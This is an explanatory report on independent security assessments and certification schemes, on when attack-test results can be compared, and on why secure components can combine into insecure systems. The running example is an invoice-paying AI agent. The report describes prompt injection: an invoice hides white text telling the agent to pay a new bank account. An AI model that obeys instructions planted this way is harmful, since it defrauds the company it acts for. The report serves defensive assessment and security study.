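# Independent security assessment and comparability standards for interoperating AI and IT systems

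## What a security assessment claims and when two can be compared

A security assessment is a structured examination of whether a product, service or organisation meets stated security claims. Most companies cannot inspect the software they buy, so they rely on someone else's assessment, and usually see only the resulting certificate, report or badge on the supplier's website. AI has made this harder because companies now connect models, agents and tools from different suppliers, and each connection gives one supplier's product some control over another's. These products are interoperating systems, meaning they are supplied separately and exchange data or instructions through a shared interface or protocol. A buyer has to decide which of them are secure enough to connect, and often which of two rivals is more secure.

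The vocabulary for describing assessments is older than AI. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the standard that sets the international standards bodies' terms, defines its subject as demonstrating that an object fulfils specified requirements. The object can be almost anything, including a product, a service, a person or a whole organisation. Because the assessment covers only specified requirements, confirming that a product meets them doesn't show whether it meets requirements that nobody wrote down.

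### Who assesses, and what they issue

ISO/IEC classifies assessments by who performs them. In a first-party assessment, the supplier examines its own product. In a second-party assessment, the examiner has a user's interest in the product, as do buyers, consumer groups and regulators who enforce product law on the public's behalf. A third-party assessor is independent of the supplier and has no user's interest in the product. A consultant whom the supplier hires and directs is still doing first-party work, because the supplier controls the assessment. The standard also distinguishes independence (freedom from another organisation's control) from impartiality (objectivity about the outcome). An independent assessor may still favour the supplier who pays for the assessment.

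Security assessments include tests and audits. A tester follows a procedure to determine a characteristic of the object, for example by trying ten thousand stolen passwords on a login page and counting how many work. An auditor gathers information and judges how far the object meets requirements set in advance. To audit the same login page, an auditor might read the company's password policy, interview the administrators and look at a sample of accounts. Auditors can examine products, but much security auditing concerns what people in a company do around the product.

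The documents that come out at the end differ too. An attestation report is an auditor's opinion on a supplier's own description of its controls, that is, of the measures it takes against security risks. The best-known kind is the SOC 2 report. The form comes from accounting, and CDEI's *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021), from a British government advisory body, lists the five elements that accountants require: three parties (the company responsible, the practitioner who examines it and the user who relies on the result), an agreed subject matter, suitable criteria, sufficient and appropriate evidence, and a conclusion. Certification is a third party's formal statement that the object meets specified requirements, and a certificate is the document that carries the statement. When a supplier makes the same statement about itself, ISO/IEC calls it a declaration. None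 of these statements is in itself a contractual or legal guarantee. (One trap: ISO/IEC uses "attestation" for every such statement, certificates included, while accountants mean the narrower thing.)

Assessors also need vetting. Accreditation is a recognised body's confirmation that an assessor is competent and impartial. Under the EU's legal definition, which CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) adopts in a technical report on assessing AI, accreditation is for a specific assessment activity. Separate standards cover bodies that certify management systems, bodies that certify products, and testing laboratories. Accreditation to certify how a company manages its security therefore does not show that a firm can break into an AI agent. Who granted the accreditation also matters, because ISO/IEC allows an accreditation body to draw its authority from government, contracts or market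 acceptance.

The assessment boundary, a common source of misreadings, separates the parts of a system that the assessor examined from those the assessor made assumptions about or left out. For example, a laboratory might examine a payment tool on the assumption that only trained staff can reach it. If the buyer then connects an AI agent to the tool, that assumption becomes false, but the certificate stays the same.

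The other is the assurance level, which grades how thoroughly someone examined the product. The European Union's *Cybersecurity Act* (2019) defines the level as an indication of how thorough the evaluation was that "as such does not measure the security" of the product, though people read it as a grade for security. A very thorough examination can establish with great confidence that a product meets a short, undemanding list of requirements. A recital to the same law, formally *Regulation (EU) 2019/881* (2019), adds that even a high level of certification cannot guarantee that a product is completely secure. The European Commission's *The Cybersecurity Act 2* (2026) proposes to repeal and replace the Act.

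### One agent and its connections

A company that receives several hundred invoices a month by email might want software to pay them. A language model alone would not help much. Without tools, it produces a list of steps that the user then carries out one by one, such as opening the document, updating the record and sending the email (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). An agent is an AI system that pursues a task by calling tools and acting on other systems. The invoice agent consists of a model and three tools, for reading email, querying an accounting database and making payments. At each step, the model specifies a tool and what to do with it, and the surrounding software runs the tool and returns the result to the model as input for the next step. Paying the supplier takes a few rounds of this process.

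The tools often come from different companies, so they need a common way to connect. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2024, is an open protocol for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* explains that a developer puts a data source behind an MCP server, and an application with an MCP client can then connect to it. The MCP specification allows the model to discover and call tools automatically. It recommends that a human be able to refuse a call, but it doesn't prescribe how users interact with the tools. One supplier's agent may therefore ask before every payment while a competitor's pays immediately, and both can truthfully advertise MCP support.

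An MCP server can also label its tools, for example as "read-only" or "destructive". These labels are hints and, in assessment terms, first-party claims. The project's maintainers warn on the Model Context Protocol blog (2026) that a server can label a tool "read-only" and delete the user's files anyway, so an application must not trust a server's labels unless it has another reason to trust the server.

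Agents also communicate with other agents. For example, the invoice agent might ask a supplier's billing agent to confirm an amount. A2A, which Google developed and the Linux Foundation now hosts, has the broadest announced support of the protocols for these exchanges. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026), a press release, explains that MCP connects an agent to tools and data, while A2A connects agents to each other across organisations. Version 1.0 of A2A includes signed "agent cards", which let one agent verify another's identity cryptographically but do not establish whether the other agent's messages are safe to act on.

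In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in content that an AI system reads, to make the system act for the attacker. For example, an invoice might contain a line of white text on a white page telling the agent that the supplier has a new bank account and that all open invoices must be paid into it today.

The attack works because a language model receives the user's request and the text of the invoice as one stream of text. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes current defences as attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that has none. Developers can train a model to prioritise the real instructions, or mark which text is data, and this may reduce the number of successful attacks. According to ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks*,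 the centre considers it very possible that nobody will ever stop prompt injection completely. If that is right, "does the agent resist prompt injection?" is a poor question for an assessor, because every agent will resist it only some of the time. The buyer needs to know how often attacks succeed, who can carry them out, and what damage they do, and it is easy to make invalid comparisons between answers of that kind.

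### Six things two assessments must share

The usual measure is the attack success rate, which is the share of attack attempts, or of attack goals, that succeed within a stated budget of attempts. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) ask when two such rates can be compared. They start with a medical analogy. Suppose 65% of patients on a new treatment survive and 40% of patients on the old one do, but the researchers counted survival after two years for the new treatment and after three for the old. The two percentages estimate different quantities, so neither more patients nor a significance test would make them comparable. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues argue that this mistake, which no competent medical researcher would make, is common in attack testing of AI systems.

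Their argument concerns success rates, but it also applies to certificates and audit reports. A buyer can compare two assessments only if they share the same boundary, set of requirements, attacker, method and scoring, configuration and date, and form of report. Each of these comparability conditions is easy to break without anyone noticing.

An assessment's result depends on its *boundary*, which sets what the test includes. For example, if one laboratory tests an invoice agent with only its email tool connected, and a second tests a rival agent with email, database and payment tools connected, the rival may do worse when it was also the only one that could lose money. The boundary matters particularly for agents. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol explain that users combine tools from several servers in one session and that the risk comes from the combination, so a tool that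 searches email is neither safe nor dangerous by itself.

*Requirements* can differ when each supplier writes its own. The European Union (2025) has a certification scheme based on the Common Criteria, an international framework for evaluating IT products. Its rules distinguish a security target, which contains the requirements claimed for one specific product, from a Protection Profile, which contains requirements for a whole category of products. Suppose one supplier claims in its security target that its agent encrypts stored invoices, and the other claims that its agent never changes bank details based on an email. Both agents may pass, but their results cover different requirements, and only the second result is relevant to a buyer worried about fraud.

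The *attacker* is a set of assumptions about access, knowledge and persistence. A tester who can only send emails is a weaker attacker than one who can also edit supplier records in the database. Persistence matters as much as access. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, at least one of *k* attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. An agent that falls for 2% of single attempts then has about a 64% chance of falling for at least one of fifty. A laboratory that tries once and a laboratory that tries fifty times could therefore report 2% and 64% for the same agent. The buyer cannot simply use the formula to convert one figure into the other, because attempts are rarely independent. If the agent blocks a given trick every time, repeating it forty-nine times does not help the attacker.

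*Method and scoring* cover which attacks the tester selects, what counts as success and how the tester combines the results. One laboratory may count an attack as successful when the agent drafts a fraudulent payment, while another may count it only when the money leaves the account. A person or, often, another AI model judges whether each attempt succeeded. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish this judge from the definition of success it is supposed to apply, because the judge is often wrong. The method of combining results can also change the figure, even when everyone agrees on the outcome of each attempt. Suppose a tester makes ten attempts at each of 20 goals, and 20 of the 200 attempts succeed, spread over 12 of the goals. The success rate is 10% per attempt, but 60% per goal if one successful attempt is enough to count the goal. Both figures are correct, and a supplier has an incentive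 to advertise the lower one.

*Configuration and date* matter because a product keeps changing under the same name. An agent that asks a person to approve every payment may do very well in a test, but the buyer may then switch the approvals off because they slow the accounts department down. Less visible settings also matter. Chouldechova and colleagues ran 100 harmful prompts at different "temperatures", a setting for how much randomness goes into a model's output. Over most of the range, the average success rate of a single attempt hardly changed, but the distribution of success across the prompts changed greatly, which is important to an attacker who can try again. The date is needed because suppliers replace models and protocols change. Granados reports that the MCP specification of 28 July 2026 dropped the opening exchange in which client and server agreed on a version and capabilities,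 and each request now carries that information. A test of an agent's MCP connection from that spring therefore covers a different interface from a test in the autumn.

Finally, assessments can differ in the *form of report*. Two laboratories might do identical work on two agents and find the same four weaknesses in each. One issues a one-page certificate because the weaknesses fall below its threshold for failure, while the other issues a sixty-page report describing all four. A buyer who relies on the paperwork will choose the agent with the certificate, and the other supplier will lose a sale because its assessor was more open.

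Real assessments will seldom match on all six points, but small differences do not always invalidate a comparison. It helps to know which system a difference favors. If one agent did better than its rival against a stronger attacker, and everything else was equal, the ranking still holds. Comparison is harder when several conditions differ at once and favor different systems, or when the documents do not contain enough information to determine which system the differences favor.

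Meeting the six conditions makes it possible to rank two products on some scale, but someone must still show that the scale measures the risks that concern the buyer. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine a tester who defines undesirable behaviour as any response containing the word "hibiscus". Two laboratories could adopt that definition, agree on everything else and produce results that are fully comparable but worthless as evidence about security.

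### The buyer's question

The company with the invoices has narrowed its choice to two agents, both of which would connect to its email, accounting database and payment tool. Supplier A holds certificates for ISO/IEC 27001, a standard for managing information security, and ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI. Supplier B holds a SOC 2 report and a certificate for AIUC-1, a newer standard written for AI agents. Outside assessors issued all four documents, but the two suppliers have no assessment in common.

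Anyone can send the company an email, and the agent will read it. The buyer wants to know how likely it is that a stranger could get each agent to pay the wrong account or send out the contents of the accounting database, once all three tools are connected and set up as the company would use them. It also wants to know which of the two agents is less likely to do this, and whether the answer will still hold after the next update.

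## What existing certificates let a buyer compare

Supplier A's two ISO/IEC certificates and Supplier B's SOC 2 report describe how the companies manage themselves, which does little to help a buyer choose between their agents. The Common Criteria is closer to what the buyer needs. *A Quantitative Analysis of Common Criteria Certification Practice*, by Kaluvuri, Bezzi and Roudier, lists objective product comparison among the standard's main aims. Governments use Common Criteria certificates to decide which firewalls, routers and operating systems their agencies may buy.

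### How a Common Criteria evaluation works

A manufacturer that wants a certificate for the firewall protecting the invoice company's network starts by writing a Security Target. This document identifies the exact product version, the threats it should resist and the security functions the manufacturer claims it has. It also defines what will be assessed, known in the standard as the "Target of Evaluation". If the manufacturer writes that a separate directory server checks administrators' passwords, the laboratory will not test the password check.

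The manufacturer also decides whether to claim conformance to a Protection Profile. The profiles the American scheme uses come with a published test procedure for each requirement, so a manufacturer can run the tests on its own firewall before paying a laboratory to run them.

The firewall then goes to an accredited laboratory. Patel (2026) describes this stage in *SoK* from experience evaluating network and server products at a commercial laboratory in the American scheme. (The title is short for "systematization of knowledge", a kind of survey paper in computer security.) The evaluators unpack the device and follow the manufacturer's instructions until it reaches the evaluated configuration, the exact settings that the certificate will cover. This may take several attempts if the instructions skip a step or use an old name for a menu.

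In most of the functional tests, the evaluator tries to make the product do something it should refuse to do. For example, the evaluator might send the firewall a broken chain of digital certificates and watch the network traffic to see whether the firewall rejects it, and for the right reason. Other tests check the product against its documentation. If the Security Target lists twelve encryption options, the evaluator offers them one at a time and may find that only nine work. The manufacturer must then correct the claim or the product.

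The evaluators then carry out a vulnerability analysis. They search public sources for known flaws in the product, work out which might apply, and try to exploit those. In doing so they play the part of a hypothetical attacker with a stated "attack potential", a rating that covers time, equipment and expertise. Evaluations based on the American profiles usually use the "basic" rating, which Patel describes as limited time, standard equipment and public knowledge.

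Finally, the laboratory sends its evidence to the national scheme in an Evaluation Technical Report. The scheme's staff review the work, issue the certificate, and publish the Security Target and a Certification Report. The technical report, which has most of the detail, stays confidential. According to Patel, the process takes months or years and costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. But more than thirty countries belong to the arrangement for recognising the result.

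### A shared list or a graded depth

The Common Criteria has two models of evaluation, and they give the buyer different information.

In the older model, the laboratory examines the product at one of seven Evaluation Assurance Levels, from EAL1 to EAL7. At higher levels, the manufacturer hands over more of its design documents and the evaluators assume a more capable attacker. But the manufacturer may write its own list of requirements, so one firewall can reach EAL4 for encryption and logging while a rival reaches EAL4 for access control. The buyer knows that evaluators examined both products to about the same depth, but not how well the first handles access control or the second handles encryption and logging.

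The American scheme has replaced these levels with exact conformance, and a 2022 revision added this model to the standard. Every product in a category must meet the same Protection Profile, and the manufacturer can neither add requirements nor leave out mandatory ones. Two firewalls certified against the same version of a profile have therefore undergone the same prescribed tests, apart from some options that the profile allows. According to Patel, exact conformance gives up the graded depth that assurance levels offer in exchange for comparability within a category.

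Even exact conformance to the profile shows the buyer only that both firewalls meet the same minimum. The certificates give no basis for ranking them. A manufacturer whose firewall is much more secure than the profile requires cannot show this within this model.

Suppliers have also made limited use of profiles when they had a choice. Kaluvuri and colleagues examined the Security Targets of 1,876 products with valid certificates and found that on average only 14% conformed to any profile, with hardware conforming more often than software. They suggest that a profile written for one group of customers may offer little advantage in the general market. Among databases and operating systems certified at EAL4 or slightly above, even products that claimed a profile differed considerably in how many security requirements they covered, though this count is a crude measure. Those that matched closely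 tended to be versions of one product or to come from one vendor. The 14% figure is not current, since the products in the study include Windows 7 and Oracle Database 11g.

Smart cards are a partial exception to the trade-off. The *EUCC Certification Scheme* page from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, lists Protection Profiles for smart cards and similar hardware, including some certified at the two highest of the five levels of vulnerability analysis. It also links to common rules for rating attacks on smart cards. Laboratories that follow these rules assess different manufacturers' cards in depth, against the same requirements and a similar attacker. This probably works because smart cards have a narrow function and their buyers largely agree on what the cards must withstand. Buyers of AI agents are far from agreeing on what those agents must withstand.

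### What gets lost on the way to the certificate

Patel sorts evaluation failures into nine classes, from badly chosen boundaries to products that change after certification. The study draws on the standard and its methodology, public profiles, published Security Targets and Certification Reports, earlier research and the author's own work as an evaluator at one laboratory in one national scheme between 2019 and 2021. Vulnerability analysis is the class furthest from that experience. The study is a good guide to how the rules can go wrong, but it is qualitative and does not estimate how often they do.

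Four of the nine classes directly affect comparisons, and the first is the boundary. A supplier can draw it so narrowly that evaluators never examine the features customers use most, or can assign security functions one after another to the "operational environment". Each of these decisions may be reasonable individually. For example, an agent's supplier could put the login page and encrypted storage inside the boundary and leave the language model outside. The certificate would be valid, but the buyer would learn nothing from it about prompt injection.

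Testing inside the boundary is also uneven. Many network products act both as a server, which answers connections, and as a client, which starts them. The server side is easy to test because the evaluator's own computer starts each connection and can vary it freely. To test the client side, the evaluator depends on whatever commands the device offers, and Patel sometimes had to copy test software onto the device. Some failures are impossible to trigger from outside, so the laboratory tests a specially modified build that customers will never receive. The certificate records a pass whichever of these methods the laboratory used.

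The prescribed tests also check each requirement separately, and nobody has to test how two features behave together. This gap is modest for a firewall but would be large for the invoice agent, whose risk comes from the combination of its tools.

The vulnerability analysis includes a search of public sources, which finds only published flaws in components that the evaluators know are there. If the manufacturer does not disclose that the firewall contains an old encryption library, nobody will look up that library's flaws. The rest of the analysis depends largely on the evaluators' skill and remaining time, and the supplier chooses the laboratory. Deeper analysis can also miss flaws. Researchers found ROCA, a flaw in how certain chips generated encryption keys, in products whose evaluators had assumed an attacker of high potential.

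A certificate covers one version of a product in one configuration, and both start to change once the product is on sale. When the manufacturer releases a security patch, customers can either install it and leave the certified version behind or keep the certified version with its known flaw. The Common Criteria has procedures for extending a certificate to updated versions, but only 22% of the certified products that Kaluvuri and colleagues studied were under this maintenance arrangement, or about 15% excluding chips and smart cards. Administrators also change the certified configuration for good reasons, such as allowing an outdated encryption method that one old device needs.

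By the end of an evaluation, the laboratory knows where its testing was thin, how far it searched for flaws and which settings it used. Patel observes that the certificate shows only whether the product was certified. A careful buyer can recover some of the missing detail, especially the evaluation's boundary and configuration, from the Security Target and the Certification Report. Patel suggests a command that would let administrators check whether a product is still in its evaluated configuration. Patel also raises the possibility of more detailed, machine-readable certificates, but wonders whether purchasing departments would read them.

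Patel lists a failure only if the product team could have prevented it, but later traces two of the nine classes, limited vulnerability analysis and drift, to the evaluation model itself. These two are among the most important for comparison, and even better-prepared suppliers could only reduce them.

### Can anyone write requirements for learned behaviour?

Patel doubts that the current method allows a Protection Profile for AI agents. A profile can list what a firewall must support, down to the encryption algorithms and key lengths, and the evaluator works through the list. A machine-learning component acquires its behaviour in training, and nobody can list that behaviour in full. The component also becomes a new version whenever its developer changes the weights, the numbers that training produces. People find out by experiment how it characteristically fails, for example on inputs crafted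 to mislead it, so a profile cannot name every failure in advance. Patel leaves open what a requirement for such a component should assert and how an evaluator would test it.

This seems right about the model but less so about the software around it. The invoice agent's payment tool is ordinary software, so an evaluator can test a requirement such as "The tool never pays a newly added account until a second person approves" in the usual way. That requirement limits the damage whatever the model does. A profile could also include a statistical requirement for the model, for example that no more than 1% of a set of malicious invoices may lead to a payment. But a profile's tests are published, and a supplier could train its agent to resist exactly those invoices. The laboratories would have to keep some attacks secret or invent new ones, and unless they shared these with each other, two laboratories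 would no longer be running the same test.

### Europe's common scheme

The European Union has put Common Criteria certification under one set of rules, the EUCC. According to *One year of EUCC* by atsec, a company that runs both laboratories and a certification body, the old national schemes in the EU have not been allowed to issue new certificates since the start of March 2026. The EUCC has two assurance levels, "substantial" and "high", and a product's level depends on how demanding its vulnerability analysis was. Certification is voluntary unless EU or national law requires it.

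The public register may be the most useful change for buyers. ENISA publishes each certificate with its certification report. A copy of ENISA's *EU Cybersecurity Certificates* lists 99 certificates, and nearly all the entries in the second half are for smart cards, security chips or software that runs on them. The exceptions include Cisco switches, Huawei routers and a smart-meter gateway, but no AI agent. ENISA also reports that a December 2025 amendment revised the rules on product series and on changes to certified products, and its guidelines now give examples of minor and major changes. This should make drift in certified products easier to manage, though suppliers still have to use the procedure.

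Other EU schemes have been slow to appear. In December 2025, seven member states complained that the Cybersecurity Act had produced only one scheme in six years (Tar and Bertuzzi, *EU review of cyber rules shows slow certification process, seven countries say*, 2025). A scheme for cloud services would be more relevant to the invoice agent, which probably runs in someone's data centre. The final draft of that scheme was still pending in February 2026 (Cullen International, *Revised Cybersecurity Act CSA2 Changes to the EU cybersecurity certification framework*, 2026). Member states disagree about whether cloud certificates should cover only technical security or also strategic risks.

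The Commission's proposed replacement for the Act would set a default of twelve months for developing a scheme. It would also let organisations certify their overall "cybersecurity posture" (Help Net Security, *EU tightens cybersecurity rules for tech supply chains*, 2026). Faster schemes could help buyers of AI products, but a posture certificate would describe the supplier, so buyers would face much the same problem as they do with Supplier A's certificates.

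None of this is law yet. Mondaq's *EU Cybersecurity Act 2 Advances Amid Member States’ Concerns Over EU Competence* describes a Council progress report of May 2026 in which governments questioned the proposal's legal basis and its rules on high-risk foreign suppliers. According to the article, talks should continue in the autumn and may produce a political agreement before the end of the year. Tar and Newman (2026), in *EU lawmakers plan early 2027 vote on strengthening cybersecurity framework*, report that Parliament has provisionally scheduled a committee vote for January 2027 and a plenary vote for March. Any agreement in 2026 would therefore probably be among governments only.

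### Certificates for companies and services

Supplier B's SOC 2 report follows criteria written by the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body. The supplier describes a system and designs its own controls. The report must cover security, and the supplier chooses whether to add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy. In a Type 1 report, the auditor gives an opinion on the design of the controls on one date. A Type 2 report also covers whether the controls worked over a period, often six or twelve months, and lists the auditor's tests and any exceptions.

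Two suppliers can meet the same criterion in different ways. One may have a manager review everybody's access rights once a quarter, while the other runs an automatic check every night, and both can receive a clean opinion. A supplier may also exclude the controls of its subcontractors, such as the company that hosts its language model, if the report discloses this. The full report usually goes only to customers and prospective customers who agree to keep it confidential. It is long and fairly informative, and buyers will learn more by reading the exceptions than by only checking that the report exists.

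The AICPA's 2017 criteria (with guidance revised in 2022) have no separate category for AI. A supplier can include an AI feature in its system description, and the auditor will test the controls around it, such as limits on who may change the model. The criteria set no limit on how often a prompt injection may succeed.

Supplier A's ISO/IEC 27001 certificate covers an information security management system, the policies and routines an organisation uses to identify and handle its security risks. The organisation sets the scope, assesses its own risks and selects controls. It must compare its selection with a reference list of 93 controls and justify any it leaves out. Auditors from a certification body check a sample of the work, return every year and renew the certificate after three. The certificate gives the scope in a sentence or two. That scope may cover the development of the invoice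 agent or only the company's head office. The audit report and the detailed list of controls normally stay private.

ISO/IEC 42001 applies the same approach to AI. An organisation must assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, and manage matters such as training data, suppliers and changes over a system's life. The auditor checks whether the organisation has processes for doing this and follows them. Supplier A could therefore document that its agent is vulnerable to prompt injection, have management accept the remaining risk under the company's own rules, and keep its certificate.

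Management-system certificates were not designed to rank products, and they cover things that a product test misses. A laboratory can attack the invoice agent for a month without learning whether former employees can still release updates, or whether anyone will respond when a customer reports a flaw. If the agent changes every week, an audit of the update process also stays useful longer than a test of one version. Buyers are mistaken when they treat such a certificate as a test result, and suppliers encourage this by putting its logo on the product page.

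FedRAMP, the American government's programme for cloud services, is closer to a common test. It sorts services into low, moderate and high impact by the harm a breach could do, and each level has a baseline of controls from a government catalogue. The provider draws the boundary of the assessment but must include the parts that handle federal data. An independent assessor tests the controls and tries to break in. On the programme's traditional route, a federal agency then decides whether to accept the remaining risk, and the provider keeps submitting vulnerability scans and has a new assessment each year.

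Two services at the same FedRAMP level have at least been assessed against the same baseline. "High" refers to the sensitivity of the data. A service at that level has met more requirements than one at the moderate level, but it may still have worse flaws. The public marketplace lists authorised services and their levels, but the detailed findings go to government agencies. As a private business, the invoice company would normally have to ask the supplier for them.

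### Labels with levels

Consumer labels are simpler. Singapore's Cyber Security Agency launched its Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme in 2020 for smart home devices such as routers and cameras. The label shows one of four levels. At the first, the manufacturer declares that the device meets basic requirements, such as having no universal default password. At the second, the manufacturer also declares that it meets requirements for how it develops and maintains the device. At the third, a laboratory analyses the software for known weaknesses, and at the fourth it also tries to break into the device.

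Each level includes the ones below it, so a shopper can compare two cameras in a few seconds. But the levels combine stricter requirements with deeper examination, so a level 2 camera may be as secure as a level 4 camera whose manufacturer paid for laboratory tests. The same caution applies to assurance levels in EU law.

Singapore also has mutual recognition agreements with Finland, Germany and South Korea. It treats Finland's label as equivalent to its own level 3 and Germany's to level 2, so a manufacturer can use one country's result in another without repeating the whole assessment. This is easier because the Singaporean, Finnish and German labels draw on the same European standard for consumer devices. Governments could recognise each other's labels for AI agents in a similar way only after they had agreed on a common list of requirements.

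### The schemes against the six conditions

The table compares each scheme with the six comparability conditions. Where a scheme lets the supplier choose, two suppliers can follow all the rules and still get assessments that a buyer cannot compare.

| Scheme | Boundary | Requirements | Attacker | Method and scoring | Configuration and date | Form of report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Criteria, exact conformance | Supplier draws it within the profile's limits | Same profile, with some permitted options | Same stated attack potential, usually basic | Same prescribed tests; pass or fail | One version and configuration | Public certificate, Security Target and Certification Report |
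| Common Criteria, assurance level without a profile | Supplier chooses | Supplier chooses | More capable at higher levels | Common methodology, but the supplier's own test plan | One version and configuration | As above |
| EUCC | Supplier chooses, within any profile claimed | Supplier chooses, unless it claims a profile | Depends on the level of vulnerability analysis | Common methodology, with extra shared rules for smart cards and similar hardware | One version or product series, with rules for changes | ENISA publishes certificates and reports |
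| SOC 2 | Supplier describes the system | Shared criteria; supplier designs the controls | None specified | Auditor's judgement and samples; an opinion with any exceptions | One date or a stated period | Full report for customers, usually in confidence |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | Organisation chooses | Shared management requirements; organisation selects controls | Organisation assesses its own threats | Audit of samples; certified or not | Three years with yearly audits; no product version | Short certificate; audit report normally private |
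| ISO/IEC 42001 | Organisation chooses | Shared management requirements for AI; organisation selects controls | Organisation assesses its own risks | Audit of samples; certified or not | Three years with yearly audits; no model version | Short certificate; audit report normally private |
| FedRAMP | Provider draws it under programme rules | Same baseline at each impact level | Common guidance for attempted break-ins | Assessor tests controls; government accepts the risk or does not | Continuous monitoring and yearly assessment | Public listing; details for government agencies |
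| Singapore's label | One consumer device | Same list at each level | Laboratory attacks only at level 4 | Declaration at levels 1 and 2, laboratory work above | One device model, for a limited period | Public label showing the level |

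## Why secure components can form an insecure system

Every scheme in the table covers a single product, service or organisation. The invoice company will connect an agent to three tools, and it would like to conclude from four good assessments that the whole system is secure. Computer scientists have studied this inference since the 1980s, mostly for military computers that hold both secret and public data, and have found that it fails for several reasonable definitions of "secure".

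### Secure machines that leak when joined

Noninterference is the best-known of these definitions. Suppose a computer has high-level users, who work with secrets, and low-level users, who must not learn them. The computer satisfies noninterference if deleting everything the high-level users typed would leave the low-level users' screens unchanged. *A General Theory of Security Properties* (Zakinthinos and Lee, 1997) explains that the original definition applied only to deterministic systems, whose inputs fully determine their outputs, and that Daryl McCullough extended it to nondeterministic systems. *Noninterference and the composability of security properties* (McCullough, 1988) shows that two systems can each have such a property while the system formed by connecting them lacks it.

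A standard example, which uses a closely related property, can be pictured as two relay stations, in London and Paris. Each station receives secret messages from its users and sends secret messages of its own at unpredictable times. A single signal ends the day for both, and each station then publicly announces whether it handled an odd or even number of secret messages. London's announcement alone reveals nothing about its users. An odd number could mean that the users sent one message, or that they sent none and the station sent one itself.

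Now an engineer connects the stations, without changing how either one works, so that every message one station produces goes to the other. Each of these messages adds one to both counts, while a user's message adds one to only one of them. If London announces "odd" and Paris "even", anyone who hears both announcements can tell that at least one user sent a secret message.

That example leaks very little, but other connections can reveal an entire secret. Ross Anderson's textbook chapter *Multilevel Security* describes a device with two secret inputs, *H*₁ and *H*₂, and a source of random bits, *R*. It publishes *L* = *H*₁ ⊕ *H*₂ ⊕ *R*, where ⊕ gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they match, and it passes *R* to the high-level users. The published bits look random to anyone without *R*. But if someone connects the *R* output to the *H*₂ input, the device publishes *H*₁ ⊕ *R* ⊕ *R*, which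 equals *H*₁ because the two copies of *R* cancel.

Most of the difficulty in combining secure components comes from feedback. In *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets*, McLean (1994) worked out which security properties each kind of connection preserves. When one system feeds another and receives nothing back, several properties are preserved, including McCullough's version of noninterference. With feedback, only some stricter properties are preserved in general, and for the others the result depends on the particular systems. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved McCullough's conjecture that noninterference is preserved when systems are connected without feedback, and found a way to connect systems with feedback that also preserves it. An AI agent operates almost entirely through feedback, since every tool result goes back into the model and influences the next tool call.

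An assessor could insist on a property that still holds when components are connected. McCullough (1990), in *A hookup theorem for multilevel security*, proposed restrictiveness. McLean recommends the simpler "separability", under which high-level and low-level activity run as if on two separate computers. But strict properties forbid useful behaviour. Zakinthinos and Lee point out that separability rules out a machine that only copies low-level events into a high-level archive, even though this leaks no secrets. If separability were applied to strangers' emails and the company's payments, no emailed invoice could lead to a payment.

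McLean's analysis also implies that an update can make a secure program insecure, even if the new version never does anything the old one could not have done. An update that only removes some of the program's random behaviour may expose a secret that the randomness was hiding. If the London station stops producing its own messages, for example, its announcement reveals whether its users sent an odd or an even number.

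Official grades had the same weakness. Under the Orange Book, an American forerunner of the Common Criteria, a computer evaluated to level B3 could in general handle Unclassified to Secret data, or Confidential to Top Secret, but no computer could handle both Unclassified and Top Secret data. Anderson's chapter explains that anyone could defeat this rule by connecting two B3 computers at the Secret level, which created a path from Top Secret to Unclassified through two properly evaluated machines.

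### The confused deputy

The invoice company has to worry about leaks, but more about an agent that misuses its authority to pay. *The Confused Deputy*, a short 1988 article by Hardy, describes a similar misuse of authority by a compiler, a program that translates source code into something a computer can run. Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time, let customers run the compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The staff had given the compiler permission to write to a system directory so that it could record usage statistics there, and the same directory contained the billing file. When a customer named the billing file for the debugging output, the operating system confirmed that the compiler could write to that directory, and the compiler overwrote the bills.

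Hardy cannot find a faulty component. The compiler could have refused to write to the system directory, but some people had good reasons to put output there. It could have checked for the billing file by name, but the directory held other sensitive files, and the staff would have had to change the compiler whenever they added one. The code was correct when its author wrote it and became wrong when someone gave the compiler an extra permission. Hardy concludes that the compiler had authority from two sources, the customer and Tymshare, and could not specify which it was using.

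Tymshare added a command for switching between the two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy prefers capabilities, which are tokens that each identify a file and permit the holder to use it. The compiler would write its statistics with its own capability and the debugging output with one supplied by the customer. A customer with no capability for the billing file could not direct anything to it.

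The invoice agent is in the compiler's position because it has the company's authority to make payments and reads text partly written by strangers. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), a security vendor's blog post, recommends capabilities for AI agents for this reason. Capabilities would help only if they were narrow. An agent with a capability to pay anyone can still take the account number from a fraudulent invoice, but an agent that can pay only a particular supplier at the account on file cannot send the money elsewhere. Assessors can also treat the confused deputy as a precise concept. *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, by Rajani, Garg and Rezk, formally defines a program that is free of such attacks and relates the definition to information-flow integrity, which concerns whether untrusted data can influence trusted results.

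### What each component assumes

Assume-guarantee reasoning is a general method for deciding whether a connection is justified. An assessment of a component supports the claim that the component guarantees *G* if its environment satisfies assumption *A*. A buyer may rely on *G* only after showing that the guarantees of everything connected to the component together imply *A*.

Suppose assessors have examined three parts of the invoice system, and all three passed.

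| Component | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Email tool | The mail server is genuine | Delivers every message unaltered, whoever wrote it |
| Agent | Everything it reads comes from people the company trusts | Requests only payments the company wants |
| Payment tool | The agent requests only payments the company wants | Pays the requested amount to the requested account, once |

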